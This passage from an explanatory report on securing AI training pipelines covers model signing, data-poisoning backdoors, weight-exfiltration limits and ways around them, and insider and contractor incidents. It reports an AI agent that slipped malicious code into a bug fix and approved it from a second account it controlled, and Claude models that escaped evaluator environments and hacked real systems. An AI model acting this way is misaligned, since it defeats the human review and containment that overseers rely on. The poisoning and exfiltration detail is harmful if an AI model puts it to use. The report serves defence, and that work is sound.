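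Because nobody can review a checkpoint by reading it, only the training job should be able to add one, and no identity in the pipeline should be able to overwrite one. The storage service can record each checkpoint's hash on arrival, and the start-up program can check the file against that hash before resuming training. This would catch a checkpoint that someone altered in storage, but not one that the training job wrote after someone tampered with its code.

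Requiring two people for every routine change would be slow, so SLSA lets organisations exempt a trusted automated program if no single person can alter its identity or code. A program that adds newly collected text every night could qualify if changes to its filter need two approvals.

Reviewers also miss harmful changes. SLSA's *Threats overview*, an early draft of the specification, describes a researcher who deliberately submitted flawed changes to the Linux operating system. Two-person review caught most of the flaws, but not all. Subtle poisoning of a large dataset is probably harder to spot than flaws in code.

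### Provenance, step by step

Provenance is a verifiable record of how a dataset or model was made. It lets the next stage check the files it receives instead of relying on everyone's permissions. SLSA advises against using permissions alone to ensure that data reaches a model only through the approved route, because such settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". The excess permissions that researchers have found in cloud accounts support that view.

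For a model trained on one dataset, the process works like this:

1. The cleaning program computes a hash of every data file and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. The hash of the manifest then identifies that version of the whole dataset. The program signs the manifest.
2. The training platform records the manifest's hash, the version of the code, the hash of the settings and the hash of any base model.
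3. When training ends, the platform hashes the finished model's files in the same way and adds the result to the record.
4. The platform signs the record with a private key that the training job cannot read.
5. Before loading the model, the next stage checks that the signature is valid, that the expected identity made it, that the model's files still match their hashes, and that the inputs are ones the team approved.

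For the training job in the earlier examples, a simplified record with shortened hashes might look like this:

```
{
  "product": { "name": "model-a", "sha256": "c81e07b5" },
  "inputs": {
    "training_set": "sha256:9f2c41d8",
    "code": "commit 4be07a12",
    "settings": "sha256:15d9f3e0"
  },
  "job": "train-run-07",
  "made_by": "training-cluster",
  "approval": "change-5521"
}
```

If the job could read the signing key in step 4, a researcher who edits the job's code could train on one dataset and sign a record that names another.

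Hashing takes little time. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 63-gigabyte model like Soofi S takes about a minute. The 108 terabytes of training data estimated earlier would take one machine 30 hours, but 64 machines could finish in 28 minutes. They could also hash each file as they read it for training, which avoids an extra pass through the data.

### The standards in 2026

Developers can use the open standard in-toto for these records. It defines a signed statement that links a product's hash to a claim about it, such as its build process or its score on a test. SLSA's levels describe how far a reader can trust the process behind such claims. The table combines SLSA's levels for source code with its *Build* levels, which cover turning source code into a finished product.

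| Level | Source code | Build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team uses version control | A provenance record exists, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | The system preserves history and records who made each change | A hosted platform creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The system continuously enforces the team's own rules | Jobs cannot influence one another or read the signing key |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | (No level 4) |

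SLSA's build level 2 makes it possible to detect changes made after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, including by insiders. Level 3 may be difficult to reach on training clusters, because jobs from many researchers often share storage and software. In November 2025, SLSA was still developing two further sets of levels, for the build environment and for dependencies. A high build level for a training pipeline is therefore not evidence that the packages it installs are secure.

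Sigstore removes the need for a permanent signing key, which could be stolen. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and a public log records the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user verifies a model by naming the identity that should have signed it and the login provider that vouches for that identity. The user has to name the signer because anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name. Maruseac notes that several accounts on Hugging Face offer versions of Meta's Llama models, and that security researchers uploaded some of them to demonstrate that a familiar name does not prove a model is authentic.

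OpenSSF Model Signing applies these methods to models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes its manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file in the model. Version 1.0 of the software appeared in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a separate specification so that programmers can write compatible tools in other languages. Sigstore is the recommended way to sign, but OpenSSF also supports ordinary key pairs and certificates, which suit a company that doesn't want signatures on its unreleased models to appear in a public log.

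Some model hubs have adopted model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, has worked with the project to sign models during upload and verify them on arrival. Frameworks such as PyTorch, which developers use to load and run models, could refuse any model whose signature fails verification, but in July 2026 Maruseac still described this as a future possibility.

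Dataset signing lags behind model signing. Google (2025) announced plans in April 2025 to extend signing to datasets, and 15 months later OpenSSF still listed this as future work. The technical obstacle is small, because the signing software treats a model as a folder of files and could treat a dataset the same way. A company that controls its own pipeline can sign its dataset manifests now.

Methods for linking the stages are also unfinished. The current format holds one claim per file, so a model that went through many steps might come with dozens of files. OpenSSF is designing a second version that puts all the claims in one file. One proposal gives each claim its own line, but then someone could delete an unfavourable line without invalidating the others. A stage that receives such a file should therefore have a list of the claims it requires and reject the model if one is missing. In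 a 2026 Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, Sharif suggests that each stage's signed statement refer to the previous one, from training data to the model's answers.

### A swapped file that the checks catch

Suppose a small pipeline cleans data, trains a model and releases it. The cleaning program writes three data files and signs a manifest of their hashes. An intruder using a storage administrator's stolen credential then replaces the second file with a poisoned one of the same name and size. Before training starts, the platform verifies the manifest's signature and hashes the files again.

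| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the stored file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00315 | 4d1a | 4d1a | Match |
| 00316 | 7be2 | e093 | No match |
| 00317 | a65c | a65c | Match |

The platform refuses to start the job and alerts the team, which restores file 00316 from the previous version.

The intruder could try to hide the swap by writing "e093" into the manifest, but then the cleaning program's signature would no longer match. Signing the edited manifest with another key would produce a valid signature from the wrong identity. A more effective attack would be to wait until the check is over and swap the file just before the job reads it. Hashing each file as the job reads it prevents this.

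Someone who controls the training code could remove the check. To catch this, the data store can report the hashes of the files it actually sends, and the training platform can include them in the model's signed record. The release program then finds "e093" where the manifest has "7be2" and blocks the model's release. The earlier check is still worth having because it can save the company from paying for a useless training run.

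### An authorised change that passes

Suppose the attacker is a data engineer at the same company who proposes adding 50,000 customer-support conversations to the training set. In 250 of them, advice to switch off a security setting follows a rare phrase. A colleague reads the summary, opens 20 conversations at random, sees nothing odd and approves the change.

Only one conversation in 200 is poisoned, so a sample of 20 has a 90% chance of containing none. The cleaning program then hashes the new files and signs the manifest. The training platform confirms that every file matches the manifest, and the release program confirms that the data and code are approved and the signatures are right. Every record in the chain is accurate, but the model still has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

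Reading 500 conversations would have reduced the chance of missing all the poisoned ones to about 8%, if the colleague could recognise one on sight. A careful review can therefore stop this attack, but provenance can't, because it only shows where the data came from. SLSA likewise states that it doesn't address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

Once somebody notices the strange advice, the team can use provenance records to trace the model to its dataset version, and from there to the engineer and the colleague who approved the change. The records also show which other models were trained on the same files. OpenSSF hopes to automate this search with GUAC, a tool that combines such records into a graph. A team would mark a dataset as bad, and GUAC would list every model that needs retraining.

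### How little poison a model needs

The 250 conversations in the example come from an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, who tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

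The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data. They ran each setup from three random starting points, which made 72 models.

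Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of its answers with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and in this experiment an increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

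The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the largest model, the poison made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or about one in 620,000. The same amount would be one token in 64 million in a dataset the size of Soofi S's, although the experiment didn't test a dataset nearly that large.

The team then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

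A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is probably less harmful than one that makes it quietly insert security flaws into code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training without further steps. They leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor planted in the first phase of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive disagree or used different conditions. In the German experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The study shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but it doesn't show that an attacker could get a dangerous one into a finished commercial model.

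### Text from the open web

Access controls can't stop an attacker from publishing poisoned documents on a website where they are allowed to post. The collection program has permission to read public pages and write them to the raw data, so it collects the poisoned text too. Provenance records start with a hash of the page as collected, so they can reveal later changes to the text but not poisoning that happened before collection.

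Hashes help in one special case, where a web dataset is a list of addresses and each developer downloads the pages separately. If the list includes a hash of each page, a developer can detect whether a page has changed since the list's author saw it. This check does not catch pages that were already malicious at that time.

Attackers would not find it hard to place 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-weight model's data.

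Reading a random sample is also unlikely to turn up a poisoned document at this scale. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens would make about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Developers therefore depend on methods that examine the content automatically. To defend against attackers who can influence training data, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deduplication, scans for poison, private tests, provenance and signed datasets in their June 2026 survey. A filter that removes nonsense would probably have caught the documents in the gibberish experiment, but deduplication probably would not have, since each document contained different random text. An attacker with a subtler aim could write documents that read normally and pass both the filter and deduplication.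 Private tests find a backdoor only if they include its trigger.

### Curated and fine-tuning data

Access controls are much more useful for data that a company commissions or selects, because the company knows everyone who can add to it. The company also has more reason to restrict access to this data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so benchmark scores would not have revealed the poisoning.

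Adding more clean data gives little protection. Limiting how many examples any one person can add or change without a check helps more. Suppose 40 outside labellers each write 2,500 examples, for a total of 100,000. If they share an account that can edit the whole set, one dishonest labeller can alter any of it. If each can write only to their own batches, that labeller would have to poison a tenth of their own work to supply 250 examples.

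A second labeller who independently repeats a random 5% of each person's work would then see 12 or 13 of the poisoned examples on average. This check works well for obviously harmful answers, but less well when both answers in a preference pair are reasonable and the dishonest labeller chooses the worse one, because honest labellers also disagree. To detect this, the team would have to look for a labeller who disagrees with others unusually often on one subject.

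Labellers should also lose write access to a batch once they hand it in, and the company should hash it at that moment. Otherwise someone could submit good work for checking and replace it afterwards.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

The best-known case of an insider disrupting model training occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. On 19 October 2024 the company confirmed that an intern had used malicious code to interfere with a training job in the intern's own team, as Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reported. Online rumours put the damage at over 8,000 processors and millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said the sabotage had not affected its commercial projects or online services, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

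A month later the company sued, demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with the project's code in June and July out of anger at how the company allocated resources. It dismissed the intern in August. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. The size of the claim suggests that the lost research time and computing were expensive, even if no product suffered.

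According to ByteDance, the intern belonged to the team and needed some access to do the work. Stricter login checks would therefore not have helped. The team seems to have lacked an enforced second approval for the code its training jobs run. A platform that started only approved versions, and recorded their hashes, would have forced the intern either to get a colleague's consent or to find a way around the platform. It would also have given the team an early clue, since a job that fails while running unapproved code is more suspicious than an ordinary failed experiment.

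### Changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can change a model's behaviour without altering its data or weights by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that a company places before each conversation for the model to follow. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had three incidents involving the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok, and a different control failed in each.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Two-person approval was either absent or optional. Users could report the change because they could see the system prompt, and xAI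 reversed it after they did.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it didn't prevent the next incident. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X, and the chatbot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented the review. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

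A review requirement that people can circumvent works only if they choose to follow it. To enforce it, the servers that run Grok would have to reject any prompt without a recorded approval from a second person, and the people who write prompts could not have permission to change that rule. In July 2025, US lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Office of Senator Hickenlooper).

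The letter followed a third incident, which began late on 7 July when an update to code that feeds into Grok restored old instructions, including one telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI didn't describe this change as unauthorised, so a second approver may well have agreed to it. An approver who saw only the changed code might not have realised which instructions it would add to the prompt. SLSA's rules address this weakness by requiring reviewers to see the result of a change, and to review text again before it moves from the place it was approved for to another.

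Publishing the prompts didn't help in July either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the instruction about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

Signing Grok's weights would not have revealed any of the three changes, because the weights stayed the same. OpenSSF plans to extend its signatures to the instruction files that AI agents use. A company can already hash the fixed part of the assembled prompt and compare the result with a list of approved versions. On 7 July, that comparison would have failed as soon as the update went live at about 11 p.m. xAI's staff began investigating the next morning, after they saw Grok's posts.

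## Keeping weights and training data from leaking

Copying a model doesn't change its hash, so a hash check can detect tampering but not theft. Theft is also harder to repair than tampering, because a team can replace a poisoned dataset with an earlier version but can't recall stolen weights. Controls against leaks therefore have to prevent copying or slow it enough for someone to intervene.

### Two early proposals

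Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) contains an early proposal for "two-party control" of all the systems that develop, train, host and deploy advanced models. Under this proposal, nobody has standing access to the critical systems. Employees who need to use one ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys, and argued that even young companies without large budgets could adopt it.

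RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government for a study of how someone might steal an advanced model's weights. The study lists 38 attack routes in nine groups, and attackers have already used most of these routes against real systems. RAND didn't score permissions, short-lived tokens and audit trails separately, so the last column of this table is an inference from how these controls work.

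| Group | Routes | Example | Effect of the three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting outdated software | Limit what the hijacked program can reach |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Finding a password in code | Limit what it opens and for how long |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software | Little |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | Help if every copy has the same rules |
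| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating a model from its answers | Little |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that hardware gives off | None |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a data centre | Little |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access | Limit what the supplier can reach |
| Recruiting or coercing people | 5 | Bribing an employee | Limit what one person can do alone |

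By this count, the controls help against five groups, which contain 19 of the 38 routes, so a company that managed its permissions perfectly but neglected everything else would leave about half the routes open. RAND warns that extra investment against one group doesn't make up for a gap in another.

RAND also defines five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

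| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant staff only, and a log of which account opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only, hardware login keys, a log that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, approval by several people |
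| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Output limits built into hardware, encryption while the weights are in use |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, with supervised access for everyone |

Most of RAND's rules about who may access the weights belong to security level 3, the lowest level that covers insiders. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable.

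### Few copies, few readers and narrow interfaces

At level 3, the weights exist in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can't make further copies, because each copy adds to the risk of theft. If each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the risks are independent, 30 copies have a 26% chance of at least one theft. In practice, later copies are probably riskier than the first, since people tend to make them for quick experiments and then forget them.

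RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access to the weights. It would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts output, at most 50 work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies. The specialists disagreed strongly about limiting access this way. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

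Narrower interfaces reduce the conflict, because most people who use the weights never need to see them. RAND's rule for level 3 is that even authorised staff can't read the weights as a file. They can work in one of three ways instead:

- **Reviewed functions.** Staff use only functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. Researchers who fine-tune the model can also send data through it and send back the corrections that training requires. The review has to consider repeated use. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a short program could call it until it had all of them.
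- **Any code, little output.** Researchers run whatever they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out very little data. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on computers with no network connection and no working ports, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

RAND acknowledges that popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work internally, reads the full weights and so does not fit any of the three arrangements in its current form. A company would have to rewrite those tools or move the work into the isolated room.

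### Approving an export

Sometimes a company does need to make a full copy, for instance to supply a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The process might go like this:

1. An engineer asks to copy one model, identified by its hash, to one named destination, and gives the reason.
2. The access service chooses an approver from outside the engineer's team and notifies the head of security.
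3. The approver confirms with the people building the data centre that they expect this model.
4. After both approvals, the storage service sends that file to that destination once, within the next four hours.
5. The service adds the new copy to the company's inventory and records all three names.

The approval covers one file and one destination, so an intruder who later takes over the engineer's account can't use that approval to send the weights elsewhere.

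Two-person approval depends on the second person being independent, so the requester can't choose, command, impersonate or bypass them. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a thief. If the approval service assigns approvers at random, a dishonest engineer has a 0.1% chance of getting an accomplice. If the engineer can ask any of 100 colleagues, the chance that at least one would help is 9.5%, and the engineer may well know which one. The service must also prevent people from withdrawing and resubmitting a request until they are assigned an accomplice.

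Approvers more commonly give in to senior colleagues than conspire with them. A junior employee will find it hard to refuse a director who says that a customer is waiting. The approver should therefore report to a different manager from the requester, and should not have to justify a refusal to the requester.

Approval from a second account doesn't always mean that a second person approved the change. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on a hacking exercise with live internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of that report, describes how one agent hid malicious code in a real bug fix for a public software project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. A company can prevent this by tying each approver's account to a verified employee and a physical login key, and allowing each person only one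 key.

The approval rule also has to apply to every way of reaching the weights. Otherwise people can bypass it, as someone at xAI did with the review of Grok's instructions. RAND lists common gaps, such as a command that forces a change through, or a way to open the files directly instead of through the usual tools.

### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025, it reported that it had introduced two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing traffic as part of ASL-3, its stricter protections for more dangerous models. In its February 2026 risk report, it listed ten controls on weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, and privileged users must log in again every hour. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even if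 the credential is valid, so a thief can't perform them with a stolen token alone.

These protections cover less than the list suggests. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". The February report defines these as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Nearly everyone whom two-person approval is meant to restrain fits this definition. The control may still stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it will. RAND's level 3, by contrast, explicitly covers insiders.

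The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls, according to the blogger's analysis, but Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them and did not say which six. The company also said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop the most capable state attackers.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not yet have matching physical security. Anthropic aims to harden its internal systems more widely by July 2027.

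Less is public about OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, notes that OpenAI's safety framework requires extra security during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, even if the company never releases them. This is useful because unreleased models are often the most capable and have the fewest safeguards. But the commentary finds the details of that security vague or missing.

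Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels as targets. It recommends level 2 for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. An outsider can't tell from these targets which controls Google has in place.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3. That seems too high for Anthropic, given the insiders it excludes. Outsiders have too little information to judge the other companies.

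### Slowing the outgoing traffic

A limit on outgoing traffic works even when every permission has failed, because weights are so large. At ten megabits a second, sending a two-terabyte weights file takes about 18.5 days. If monitoring staff notice the transfer after one day, the thief has 108 gigabytes, or 5.4% of the file.

The limit also makes short-lived credentials much more useful. A thief with a stolen one-hour session can take only 4.5 gigabytes, about 0.2% of the weights, and then needs another session.

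Ordinary use of a model can continue under such a limit because text is small. At four bytes per token, ten megabits a second carries about 300,000 tokens a second. Checkpoints are too large to move between data centres under the limit, so those transfers need a separate route that requires export approval.

The figure of 18.5 days assumes that the thief sends the whole file over one connection. A thief could do much better.

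| Method | Data to move | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, one connection | 2 TB | 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days |
| Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | 500 GB | 10 Mb/s | 4.6 days |
| Also only a quarter of the model | 125 GB | 10 Mb/s | 28 hours |
| Also over four connections | 125 GB | 40 Mb/s | 7 hours |
| Full weights onto a portable drive | 2 TB | 1 GB/s | 33 minutes |

RAND notes that models still perform decently when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, and that even part of a model may be dangerous. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one token. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

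A thief can get around a limit on each connection by opening more connections, so a company should cap the total amount of data leaving the protected environment. Portable drives need physical measures. At level 3, RAND recommends disabling USB ports for unapproved devices and searching the premises for unauthorised equipment about once a month.

RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is far stricter than ten megabits a second. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take about 570 years. For researchers who need more, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month each, with a firm limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One dishonest researcher would then need 167 years to copy two terabytes. But someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes a year, or all the weights in 4-bit form within ten months. That yearly total is also well above RAND's example ceiling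 of 1% of the weights a year, so a company that uses quotas should cap the total across all accounts as well.

RAND's specialists disagreed about traffic limits. Some considered them extremely useful for prevention, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their effectiveness depends largely on the size of the model. At ten megabits a second, an attacker could copy out the 63 gigabytes of Soofi S in 14 hours, a single unmonitored night. RAND accepts that the limits may stop working if small models become dangerous enough to need protection.

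### Small files and the Linwei Ding case

Traffic limits don't protect documents. At ten megabits a second, the 108 terabytes of training data in the earlier example would take 1,000 days to send, but a 50-megabyte folder of salary records or chip designs would take 40 seconds.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had access to confidential information about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, according to the US prosecutors who indicted Ding in March 2024. From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied this information from Google's files into the notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal cloud account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

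Like the ByteDance intern, Ding had legitimate access, so login checks and short-lived tokens could not have prevented this. Turning the text into new PDFs also defeats any system that looks for the hashes of confidential files in outgoing traffic. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the door records in the audit trail wrongly showed him at work.

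The interfaces that protect weights wouldn't have helped much, since engineers have to read designs to work on them. RAND likewise considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many more people need to know it. The best defences here are to divide documents by project, block uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, and look for people who read far more than their work requires. Each would have made Ding's method slower or easier to notice, though someone determined could still photograph a screen.

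### Models that repeat what they learned

A fine-tuned model can leak training data without anyone copying a file, as in the earlier example of an assistant that answers questions about salaries. The Microsoft paper *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposed the strict remedy mentioned there, which is to let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. The paper assumes that the base model was trained only on public data.

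The simplest way to follow the rule would be to train one model on all the data and give it only to people with access to all of it, but often nobody has that access. Suppose a company has 100 employees and 1,000 documents. Everyone can read 400 of the documents, only the 40 engineers can read another 300, and only the ten people in finance can read the last 300.

| Model for | People | Documents it can learn from | People × documents |
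|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Engineers | 40 | 700 | 28,000 |
| Finance | 10 | 700 | 7,000 |
| People who can read everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

A model for more people can learn from fewer documents. If an administrator names the group, the system only has to find the documents that everyone in it can read. If not, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the highest product of people and documents. Finding the best one exactly can take far too long in a large company, so they use a shortcut:

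1. Take each different access list that appears on any document.
2. Find all the documents that everyone on that list can read.
3. Add anyone else who can also read all those documents.
4. Multiply people by documents, and keep the combination with the highest result.

In the example, the model for everyone has the highest product, but it contains no engineering or finance knowledge. The highest product is therefore not always the most useful choice, and a company may do better to name its groups and pay for several models. Microsoft offers an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents.

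Bhatt and colleagues argue that weaker defences can't replace the rule, because they only make a leak less likely. Removing names and account numbers from the data doesn't hide a business strategy. A filter on the model's answers can detect a credit card number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document that the employee receiving it isn't allowed to read.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for each record, but the guarantee weakens when many records contain the same secret. It adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.105, which is strong protection for one document. But if 200 documents discuss the same planned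 merger, the limit for all of them together is e^(200 × 0.1), or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Adding enough noise to protect the whole group would make the model useless.

The rule is difficult to apply in practice because it depends on correct access lists, and many documents are open to more people than their owners realise. Permissions also change after training. An engineer who moves to sales must lose access to the engineering model as well as the documents. If someone restricts a document that a model was trained on, the company has to withdraw the model from everyone who lost access, or retrain it without that document. Provenance records show which models were trained on the document.

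The access rule also needs to cover people who receive the model's output. If an assistant drafts a reply from Alice to Bob using documents that only Alice is allowed to read, Bob could learn their contents. Bhatt and colleagues found that Bob can cause this deliberately by hiding instructions in the email Alice is answering. They therefore extend the rule to documents the assistant looks up while it works, and require that every recipient be allowed to read them.

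### Contractors and data suppliers

Outside firms need access for good reasons, but the developer doesn't hire their staff or run their computers. In April 2026, a small group from an online forum exploited this to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people for AI training work.

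The group showed Bloomberg that it had access to the model and said it hadn't used it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had no sign that the activity had gone further. eWeek noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that it was unclear which supplier was involved.

The Mercor data helped the group find the model, and the contractor's credentials gave them access to it. A developer should therefore assume that outsiders know the address of every internal system, and make sure that the address alone doesn't let them in. Anthropic's rule against requests from unapproved networks would help in a case like this if it also covered suppliers' accounts, unless the outsiders could work through the contractor's own machine.

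Anthropic's August risk report describes a leak that may be the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks and included access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors got no weights or customer data.

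Ninety minutes is a fast response, but it came only after weeks in which no alert had worked. Least privilege would have helped more. A labeller's key should give access only to the models they are working on.

The number of outsiders makes careful vetting difficult. The suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. During that time, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. It had also switched off the log of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because it had saved the conversations separately from that log. It searched them and found no clearly concerning misuse.

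### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are harder to restrict than labellers because a good test may require deep access. Developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a proper assessment, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google.

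One proposed framework matches protection to access. It compares six types of access, from asking the model questions to using the developer's computing systems, against seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. An evaluator who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice only needs to ask it questions. One who studies its internal workings needs much more access, but could run analysis code on the developer's server, with a limit on output, instead of receiving the weights. In both cases, the access can expire on the last day of the test.

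The evaluator's systems also matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator let Claude models reach the internet, where they broke into real computer systems. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

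### Copying a model through its public interface

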